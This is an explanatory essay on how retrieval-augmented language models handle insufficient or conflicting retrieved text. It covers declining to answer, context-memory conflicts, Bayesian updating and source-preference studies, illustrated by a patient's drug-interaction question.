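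Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In one standard set of questions that need several facts, the retrieved text was insufficient for 55%. Models from 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient text, often because they had learned the answer in training or could fill in a missing step. A system that refused every such question would withhold many correct answers.

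Retrieved text made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Many of the extra answers were right, but models given insufficient text often answered wrongly instead of declining.

Joren and colleagues reduced the errors by using the sufficiency label and the model's confidence together to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, then withholding those answers. The share of correct answers among the rest rose by 2–10%. In the patient's case, a model that had learned the forums' claim would still have high confidence, so one of the two inputs to the prediction would be misleading.

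Newer products seem better at declining to answer after a failed search. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini searched on 183 news questions and got 154 right. On the other 29, it chose "not enough information" 24 times. Grok 4 Fast chose it on 24 of the 25 questions it didn't get right. The test made this easier by listing that option with every question, which a patient wouldn't do.

### How often models guess

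The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures guessing when a model has no search tool. It asks factual questions from professional and academic fields. The current version has 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a guide from the firm that runs the benchmark. Its "hallucination rate" is roughly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

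The guessing rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results on news questions imply that, without a search tool, the rate was about 8% for Grok 4 Fast, 22% for GPT-5 mini and 29% for Mistral Small. These rates might have been higher if the test had not offered "not enough information" as an answer.

A guessing rate measures how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 20 gives 12 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 20% of the other 60 also gives 12. The number of errors a user sees therefore also depends on how many questions the model fails to answer correctly.

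Unlike most benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's overall index gives developers some incentive to reduce guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding guesses for 5%.

The guessing rate is a poor predictor of how often a model searches. GPT-5 mini's rate was not much lower than Mistral Small's, yet GPT-5 mini searched on 92% of the news questions and Mistral Small on only 20%. AA-Omniscience also can't show how a model behaves after reading an insufficient passage.

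### Three hard cases for retrieval

#### A question with a false premise

The patient might ask which drug to take first, assuming they are safe together. A search for her exact question would mostly find pages about timing that make the same assumption. Xie and colleagues' test includes a simpler example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A search may not correct that assumption either, because few people write pages saying that tigers don't lay eggs.

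Their results suggest that better retrieval could help a lot. Across all types of unanswerable question, six models declined to answer only 16–20% of the time when the search results contained only misleading support for an answer, but 89–99% of the time when the results contained only signs that the question was unanswerable. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents contained such signs. Some of the difference in how often the models declined may arise because questions with clear warnings online are easier to recognise as faulty.

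When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents with such warnings for each question, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked the documents too low. Refusals rose more, by 11.5 points on average, when the researchers changed the instructions by telling models they could decline, showing them examples or having them first check whether the question was answerable. These changes lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

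A system could also search for the assumption separately. A search for "Are these two drugs safe together?" is much more likely to find the liver article than one for "Which should I take first?" But the model would first have to judge that the assumption is worth checking, which again depends on how well it can assess its own knowledge.

#### A passage the model lacks the background to read

The liver article might never use the word "damage" and instead report that patients' ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells, rose to five times the normal limit. A model that doesn't know what ALT indicates could read the right passage and not recognize the rise as a sign of liver damage.

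Better retrieval can supply this kind of background, since a second search would find an explanation of ALT. Such explanations are common, so a few publishers' opt-outs are unlikely to remove them all. But the model needs to notice which term it has misunderstood, and each explanation may contain more unfamiliar terms.

Retrieval helps less when a model must judge how far to trust a study based on patient records. A textbook passage can explain that patients who take both drugs may have been sicker to begin with, but applying that to the article's particular patients takes skill as well as information. Joren and colleagues found that even strong models gave some wrong answers when the text was sufficient, and that smaller models did so more often. Singh and colleagues found that larger, more heavily trained models gain more accuracy from retrieval, which is consistent with the need for skill.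 Neither result isolates the effect of background knowledge, because larger models are also better at reasoning and following instructions.

#### A judgement that rests on hundreds of articles

A pharmacologist who has read hundreds of drug-safety studies may have a sense of how often early warnings from patient records turn out to be right. None of those studies states the rate, but her sense of it affects how seriously she takes the liver finding. If someone has published a review that measures the rate, a model can retrieve it like any other fact.

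Without such a review, the model would have to do the research itself. Three hundred articles of 5,000 words each would fill nearly 6,000 passages of the length that Shao and colleagues used, and their system gave the model three passages per question. A retriever also picks the passages most similar to the question, which may not be a fair sample of the field. Warnings that other researchers later disproved might use different words or attract less attention, and the model would then overestimate how often warnings are right.

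Agents that run many searches and keep notes could do better, but current models still have difficulty combining scattered evidence. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can combine evidence from long professional documents. The test uses 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed 33.2% of the tasks.

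Strict grading explains part of that low score, because a single missed requirement fails the whole task. The test has 1,275 requirements, or about 13 per document. If each document had one task, a model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would pass only about a third of them. But the test gives models the documents, while the patient's model would have to find hundreds of articles and get permission to read them.

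Training on the articles might build this kind of judgement gradually, without the model having to reread them all for each question. The compliance gap experiments did not test for it, so it is unclear how much of it models gain from training or lose when journals opt out. Better retrieval could help by finding more of the articles and sampling them more fairly, but the model would still have to weigh them against each other.

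## When a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned

Suppose the patient's model searches and finds the journal's article. The article's liver warning contradicts the forums' claim that the drugs are safe together, which the model learned in training. Researchers call a contradiction between a retrieved passage and a model's parametric knowledge a context-memory conflict. The Deference premise is that the model follows the passage when the passage is right, and not otherwise.

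In this research, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives from its weights alone. A model can keep a false belief after reading a true passage, as when it reads the liver article and still tells the patient not to worry. It can also drop a true belief for a false passage, as when it would give the correct dose of a drug from its weights but repeats a wrong one from a web page. A fair test has to include both situations, because a model could avoid the first error by accepting every passage and the second by ignoring every passage.

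### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an ideal to compare models with. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model is 80% confident in A, but a source that is right 90% of the time on such questions gives B. The probability of B is then:

P(B | source gives B) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

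In 100 such cases, B would be true in 20, and the source would give B in 18 of those. A would be true in the other 80, and the source would wrongly give B in 8 of those. So B is right in 18 of the 26 cases where the source gives it. The model should switch to B but still assign a substantial probability to A.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. If r is the source's reliability:

odds of B afterwards = odds of B before × r / (1 − r) = (1/4) × 9 = 9/4

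*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logarithm of r / (1 − r) as the ideal weight of a source with reliability r when there are two possible answers. The model should therefore switch to the source's answer whenever the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. If both are 80%, the two answers are equally likely.

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, meaning that the model is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. It also assumes that the source is equally reliable whichever answer is true. That may not hold for medical journals, which probably publish warnings more readily than reports that found no harm.

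The errors in the model's belief and in the source must also be independent. Suppose the model's belief came from an old review that the article corrects. The article already takes the review into account, so the model shouldn't count the review against it again, and the probability of B should be closer to 90%. The opposite problem arises if a model learns a claim from a forum and then retrieves a thread from the same forum, because the formula would treat the thread as new evidence even though it adds almost nothing.

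*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that real models generally violate the rule when they update on text in their input, but concludes that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Larger models came closer to following the rule, and some updates matched it.

A model can also easily abandon an answer it gives consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3 on 995 questions it had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. When they added misleading text, such as a conversation in which other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Beliefs held up better when the model also knew related facts. In one test, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the facts with the most support of this kind and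 by 28.8% on those with the least.

### Why early studies seemed to disagree

Early experiments appeared to give opposite answers about how models handle these conflicts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models ignored the passage about 47% of the time and a later one in which they updated their answers about 96% of the time. These results are closer than they look, because the first figure counts ignoring the passage and the second counts following it. But the models in the 2021 study could have followed the passage at most about 53% of the time, which still leaves a gap of at least about 43 points.

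The 2021 study was by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues give a range instead of a single figure. A model trained on Natural Questions returned to its learned answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on a set of news questions did so up to 75% of the time. They also used a measure that later researchers adopted:

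memorisation ratio = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the passage)

This ratio leaves out answers that match neither, which were common in these tests.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. If a program replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a passage about the American capital, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting an answer that contradicted the model's own, with details that fitted the new answer. Many of these new answers were false, but where the model's belief was wrong, the new answer could be true. With these passages, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% on questions about people, places and works, which is where the 96% comes from. Across eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on these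 questions, and from 2.6% to 44.9% on yes-or-no questions that needed several facts.

Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names, and the models mostly kept their own answers. Because the models and questions were the same, this is good evidence that passage quality explains much of the disagreement. With the swapped names, larger models kept their answers more often than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they were better at detecting that the text made no sense.

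Training also explains some of the reliance on memory. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on questions paired with a single retrieved passage, which did not always contain the answer, so training could reward answering from memory. The models relied on memory more when the training passages were worse. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions for models trained with several passages per question.

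Jeripity Venkata places both studies in the same category, in which the model sees one passage and nothing else prompts it to draw on its own belief. The passage's coherence matters most in these cases. In a second category, the conversation also contains the model's belief, for instance because the model has already given its answer, and the strength of that belief matters more. In a third, the instructions tell the model whether to use the passage or its belief.

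### What newer models do

Jeripity Venkata tested the three categories on five models, with 450 questions about subjects such as who directed a film. Each question came with one flat, false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then told it that a new source disagreed. In a third, with 100 of the questions, the instructions told it to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

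| Model | Sentence alone: little-known → well-known subjects | After the model had answered: little-known → well-known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 71% |

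These results are encouraging for the patient if her model is given only the journal article, because a model that accepts almost any single statement would probably accept the liver warning. But every statement in this test was false, so a model that accepted one was replacing either a correct answer or a different wrong one. The test didn't check whether a true statement would correct a model's wrong answer.

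Deference requires models to give up false beliefs more readily than true ones. In a version where the user reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the sentence in 83% of cases where its answer was wrong and 57% where it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Claude, for example, followed the sentence in 95% and 93% of these cases, respectively.

Jeripity Venkata also separates two properties of a belief. Its strength is how often the fact appeared in training, which the study estimates from Wikipedia page views. Its uniqueness is whether the training text gave one version of the fact or several competing ones, which the study estimates from how rarely people edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.002). Stronger beliefs were harder to change, but uniqueness made no detectable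 difference.

That may be because film directors rarely change, and because the measure counted all edits to the entry, including those unrelated to the fact. An earlier study that included changing and disputed facts found that uniqueness was the better predictor. The patient's model may have a belief that is both strong and unique, because it was trained on many posts and none of them contradicted the belief. An opt-out can increase a false belief's uniqueness by removing the only source that contradicted it.

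The test is a limited guide to search products because its sentences named no source and the models had no search tool. A model may also treat an unqualified statement before a question as something the user wants it to assume. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already have successors, which may behave differently.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested on 31 open models whether coherent passages change models' answers more than flat statements do, which Jeripity Venkata did not test. They replaced a false sentence about a country's capital with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The false answer became more likely in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

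The study's other results show that this behaviour is unstable. Larger models tended to keep their learned answers more often. Models also tended to keep facts about frequently mentioned countries more often than facts about obscure ones. This pattern disappeared in two of the larger Qwen3 models, possibly because they had enough training text to learn the obscure facts well. Further training after pretraining made Qwen3 rely less on memory and one version of Ministral rely more on it. In one model, rewording the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by 95 percentage points. A figure for how often a model follows retrieved passages therefore means little without the exact prompt.

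The wording of the claim also matters. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on false claims written in 19 styles. Formal language, commands such as "Remember that…" and appeals to authority were especially persuasive, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were less so. This could work against careful sources. A medical article might say that the combination "may be associated with" liver injury, while a forum post says flatly that it's fine. Naming the journal might offset this by adding an appeal to authority. But the study only tested models with up to 30 billion weights, on simple claims such as "London is the capital of France".

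### The right behaviour depends on the task

A model is sometimes right to follow a false passage. If someone asks for a summary of an article, the model should report what the article claims, even if it has learned otherwise. If someone asks a factual question and the passage is a distraction, the model should ignore it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested how well models adjust. It kept the facts the same and changed the task, asking models to copy from a passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from their own knowledge, or report both views. The plausible contradictions came from real questions for which sources support more than one answer.

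When GPT-5.2 had to answer from what it had learned in training, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed. So the passage interfered with the model's answers in the first task, and what it had learned interfered in the second.

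This seems to conflict with GPT-5.5's 6% in Jeripity Venkata's test, where telling the model to use its own knowledge worked very well. But the tests used different passages as well as different models. An instruction may be enough to make a model disregard one flat sentence but not a realistic passage with supporting details.

The best answer to the patient's question would report both claims with their sources. She would learn that a journal has linked the combination to liver damage, that many people online call it harmless, and that she should check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking both. Even if the model weighed the evidence badly, she would know that the sources disagree. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) is about this kind of transparency.

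Context-memory conflicts can also distort test results, because researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model had to answer from a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. It did so, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). A grader that had learned the forums' view of the two drugs might likewise mark the correct warning as an error.

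### Confidence and plausibility as filters

A model that can't check a passage might still use two clues: how confident it is in its own answer and how plausible the passage seems. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both. They wrote 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate, a medical reference for doctors. For each question, they gave models the original passage and up to ten altered versions, with errors ranging from slight to absurd.

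When only the passage was right, the six models from 2024 kept their own answer in just 4–7% of cases. When only their own answer was right, they followed the false passage much more often, from 31% of cases for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 61%. They followed the passages partly because the standard prompt told them to answer from the retrieved text.

Without a retrieved passage, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, but the correct figure in UpToDate was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct passage, and to 45 mg when the passage was altered to give that figure. When the passage gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. The model therefore rejected the most extreme error but accepted a smaller, more plausible one that could still harm a patient.

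Models were also somewhat less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident in their own answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, that likelihood fell by 1 to 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then tried to use this to choose between the model's answers with and without the passage. They compared the model's confidence in each answer, adjusted for models generally being more confident when they have a passage, and used the more confident answer. The share of cases in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. These rates are lower than those above because Wu and colleagues calculated them differently. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but most passages in the test were false by design, so the test favored relying more on memory.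 With mostly true passages, the same method could make a model less accurate.

Both clues would probably mislead the patient's model. It has high confidence in what it learned from the forums, and its estimate of the warning's plausibility would depend partly on that same belief. Important new findings often look implausible to someone who has learned the opposite.

Instructions to weigh the evidence have the same weakness. In one prompt, *FutureBench* (2026) tells a model to "prefer your own knowledge" if the retrieved text seems "possibly incorrect". *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead prompts a model to update its beliefs more when a source is more reliable. That is closer to Bayes' rule and would suit the patient better, but only if the model can tell which sources are reliable.

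### Making a model follow the passage

Developers who want a model to rely on its search results can change how it chooses its words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted P(y) ∝ P(y | passage, question) × [P(y | passage, question) / P(y | question)]^α

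Here y is a possible next token and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At α = 0, the model behaves as usual. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for conflicts between the context and what the model had learned.

Suppose that without the article, the patient's model gives "safe" a probability of 90% and "harmful" 10%. After reading the article, it gives them 60% and 40%, so it would still call the drugs safe. With α = 1:

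safe: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4

harmful: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6

Dividing each by their sum gives "safe" 20% and "harmful" 80%, and the model passes on the warning.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the method counts the passage more than once. The article multiplied the odds of "harmful" by 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. Context-aware decoding multiplied them by 6 again, to 4:1, as if a second, independent article had reported the same finding. In the earlier example, an ideal updater using this method with α = 1 would treat a 90% reliable source as almost 99% reliable. This helps if a model gives passages too little weight, but the formula works the same way whether or not the passage is true. If the patient's model had learned the correct warning and then read a supplement shop's denial, the same calculation could remove the warning.

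The main test of the method did not measure this risk. It used passages with swapped names, like those of Longpre and colleagues, and counted an answer as correct if it repeated the false name. On this test, a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights improved its score from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its accuracy with unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so the method helped it use true information too. But two models that already read passages well became slightly less accurate on the unaltered ones. Later versions, such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), are designed to prevent the adjustment from making answers worse.

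The other approach is to train a model to trust passages. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data and rewarded the model for giving the swapped name, which taught it to repeat false statements. On questions from the training set, its memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, it also became 4 to 7 points more accurate on questions unlike those it had trained on.

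A simple calculation shows when such training pays. Suppose that in 1,000 conflicts either the passage or the belief is right. One model follows 60% of passages, whether or not they are true. After training, it follows all of them:

| Passages that are right | Share the model follows | Keeps a false belief | Drops a true belief | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 1,000 | 60% | 280 | 180 | 460 |
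| 700 of 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 60% | 160 | 360 | 520 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 600 | 600 |

In both cases, training ends one kind of error and makes the other more common. The total number of errors falls only if passages are right in more than half of the conflicts. Following every passage therefore makes sense for a hospital whose system searches only drug regulators and good journals. It is much riskier on the open web, where the model would repeat whatever the search engine found.

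To do better, a model has to treat true and false passages differently. *ReCon* (2026) describes training data designed for this. The model first answers each question without any documents. If it is right, one type of training example shows it only false evidence, so that it learns to keep its answer. If it is wrong, the matching type shows it only true evidence, so that it learns to change its answer. A model can't succeed on both types by always following the passage or always ignoring it.

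If the trainers believed the forums, they would label the journal's article as the false evidence and teach the model the wrong lesson, just as they would when training it to decide when to search. The training could still help with the patient's question if the model learned general signs of reliability, such as whether a passage reports data, and applied them to facts the trainers never covered.

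Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained models to hold on to what they had learned when the input was misleading. This training made newly learned rare facts about 30% less fragile. It would presumably also protect any false claims the model had learned.

### A belief from forums and a correction from a journal

Even an ideal updater could fail the patient. Suppose years of unanimous forum posts have made her model 95% confident that the drugs are safe together, and that the journal is right about 90% of such warnings. Bayes' rule then gives:

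P(harmful) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

The model would conclude that the drugs are probably safe. It applies the rule correctly, but its initial 95% confidence that they are safe is too high because it treats many posts repeating one claim as strong evidence. If it identified forums as the source of the claim and lowered its confidence to 60%, the same article would raise the probability of harm to 86%.

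To make that correction, the model needs a usable record of where its belief came from, which training doesn't reliably preserve. Developers, however, can see which publishers opted out and which subjects those publishers covered. They could train the model to give its own beliefs less weight on those subjects, or instruct it, for example, to treat its memory of drug interactions as a guess. The model would then also give less weight to many true beliefs about common drugs, so this would be safe only if the retrieved passages were good.

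Opt-outs strengthen the case for following retrieved passages from publishers that refuse AI training. A model trained without a good source is more likely to hold false beliefs, and when it disagrees with an article from that source, the article is more likely to be right. But a rule that favours every retrieved passage would also favour the open sites that gave the model its false belief. If the article were blocked and the search returned only a supplement shop's page, that page would confirm the false belief.

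On present evidence, a strong model that finds only the article would most likely pass on the warning. GPT-4o and Claude Opus kept their own wrong answer in only about 4% of the ClashEval cases where the passage was right, and newer models follow single statements very readily. A model is less likely to pass on the warning if the search also returns forum threads, because Xie and colleagues found that models keep their original answers much more often when another passage supports them.

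None of these experiments recreates the patient's situation, in which a model learns a false belief because a reliable source is missing and then reads that source. To test this situation directly, researchers could train a model on health forums but not on medical journals, then show it true articles from the journals and false posts from the forums. They would need to report separately how often the model kept a false belief and how often it dropped a true one. The model would satisfy Deference if it learned to trust the articles and not the posts, but not if it followed both equally.

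## When retrieved sources contradict each other

A search on the patient's question might return the journal's article along with several forum threads where people call the combination safe. Researchers call a contradiction between two retrieved passages an inter-context conflict. The Ranking premise is that the system can tell which source to trust in such a conflict. A developer could assign trust scores in advance, or the model could infer which source to trust from the passages and the names attached to them.

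### Why sources disagree

Two pages can contradict each other even when both were written carefully and honestly. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Trained annotators then labelled how the results for each question related to one another.

| Relation between the results | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
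|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the *Titanic* set sail | Answers plainly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combines the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Sets out the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Prefers the newest figure | 62 |
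| Misinformation | When a television season came out, with one page giving the wrong date | Ignores the false page | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, and they think this is because search engines already rank such pages low. They also chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. The labels describe only what the search returned. If the journal blocked search tools, the patient's results would all call the drugs safe, and an annotator would probably see no conflict.

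With the article included, her results could fit three of the types. The forum posts may be outdated, since they predate the article, or they may be misinformation. Or the two sides may disagree. In that case the model should describe both neutrally, but doing so could give a forum thread the same standing as a study of patient records.

Models from 2024 and 2025 correctly identified the type of conflict between sources for 53–65% of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, 59–68% of their answers handled the conflict in the recommended way, and telling the models the correct type raised this by about 24 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on conflicting opinions, where only 36.2% of its answers were suitable and the rest often gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When it had to name the type of conflict before answering, the share of suitable answers rose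 to 73.3%, so a large part of the problem was that it had answered without first identifying why the sources disagreed.

### What made a passage convincing in 2024

An early experiment tested which passages win when a model has to choose. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gathered web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and repeated this with many pairings. A paragraph's score was its win rate:

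win rate = share of pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supports

The best predictor of winning was how closely a paragraph matched the question, though not for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

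That would favour a forum thread whose title repeats the patient's question over an article with a technical title. But the models received only the text, without web addresses or publication dates. They were also 2023 models, including LLaMA-2 and an early Claude. Later experiments included the sources' names.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name by inventing everything else. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, places, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a company's headquarters, to create 7,440 pairs of contradictory claims. No model could have learned which claim in a pair was true, and the two claims were about equally plausible.

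Each claim appeared in a small table, so writing style could not influence the result. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They then asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, which version was correct, and measured how far the names changed the answer:

source preference = P(A | A comes from source x, B from source y) − P(A | no sources named)

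Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If A is then attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 70%, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes the effect of anything else that made the model favour A. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

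All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Their combined ranking put government sources first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Within a source type, models tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

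The tables contained no evidence of which claim was true, so the best answer was that nobody could tell. When Schuster and colleagues offered that answer as an option without naming any sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

A model's stated trust in sources is a poor guide to which ones it follows. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. Wan and colleagues had similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with how often they sided with it over a conflicting one.

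### What invented sources leave out

The experiment shows how models treat types of sources, but the patient's results come from particular sources. It included no medical journals or forums. Its claims were equally plausible, whereas the patient's model has already learned that one of the claims in her results is false. The models also had to choose an option without reasoning first. A general ranking of source types can also be wrong in a particular case. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, even though Oppenheimer was an individual and *Pravda* was an institution.

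Real source names fill part of this gap. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items that had the same content but were attributed to different sources. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other. Some of these preferences were sensible. When models picked research papers, they chose those attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health, but 19% if it was computer vision. A well-known journal's name would probably make models more likely to favor the liver warning, although a small journal's name might not.

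Other preferences were less sensible. Models consistently favoured journals whose recent papers were cited more, but some preferred news sources with fewer followers. One small model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Models also tended to treat similar-looking names as the same source, so a supplement shop could be trusted like a journal if it imitated the journal's name. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed.

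In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in live searches for products, hotels and research papers. They first identified which sites each model preferred among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met an extra requirement and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

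Hiding the names and addresses weakened the preference, so the names themselves had an effect. The preference was also stronger in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. The result shows that a source's name can outweigh the content of its page, although choosing a hotel is different from deciding whether a drug is dangerous. Favoring a source by name helps when that source is also the more reliable one. But all 12 models preferred Walmart and only two preferred Target, a similar shop, which suggests that familiarity may matter as much as quality.

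### How much should copies count?

Suppose that a source that is right 90% of the time gives answer A, and a source that is right 60% of the time gives B. If these are the only possible answers and were equally likely at first, A is the better choice. Now suppose that other sites copy the weaker source. If a model treats each copy as an independent witness, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of A = (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ = 9 / 1.5ⁿ

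where n is the number of pages that give B.

| Pages that give B | Probability of A, counting every page | Probability of A, counting one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 54% | 86% |
| 6 | 44% | 86% |
| 10 | 14% | 86% |

A model that counts every copy as a separate source switches to B at six pages, even though the pages after the first add no new information. It would switch at three pages if the weaker source were right 70% of the time, and at 11 if that source were right 55% of the time. A model that counts all the copies as one source keeps its answer no matter how many there are.

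If six pharmacists had instead each checked the combination separately and found no problem, and each was right 60% of the time, then B would be slightly more likely. Many cases fall in between. Ten threads that repeat the conclusions of three people who looked into the question separately should count as three sources. The model therefore needs information on how many separate origins a claim has, which the pages often don't provide.

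The web makes this problem worse for the patient, because only one journal has reported the liver finding, while anyone can copy a forum post. When reputable sites refuse retrieval, fewer reliable sources remain to counter the copies. If the retriever picks one forum post for the patient's question, it will probably pick the copies too, so a system that passes three passages to the model could pass the same post three times and leave out the article.

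Copying can also help reliable sources, since news stories could bring the liver finding to the patient even if the journal blocked access. But those stories would all rest on one study, so they should add little to the model's confidence in the finding.

### Models respond to repeated text

Schuster and colleagues tested repetition by setting one government source against social media users, the type they treated as least credible. They varied how the less credible claim appeared and measured how far the average source preference moved:

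| How the social media claim appeared | Shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to preferring the social media claim. In the third, they kept their preference for the government source. The models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people posted it. A sensible reader would do almost the opposite with the last two rows, because a second user may add evidence, while one user posting the same thing twice does not.

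The researchers then told models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

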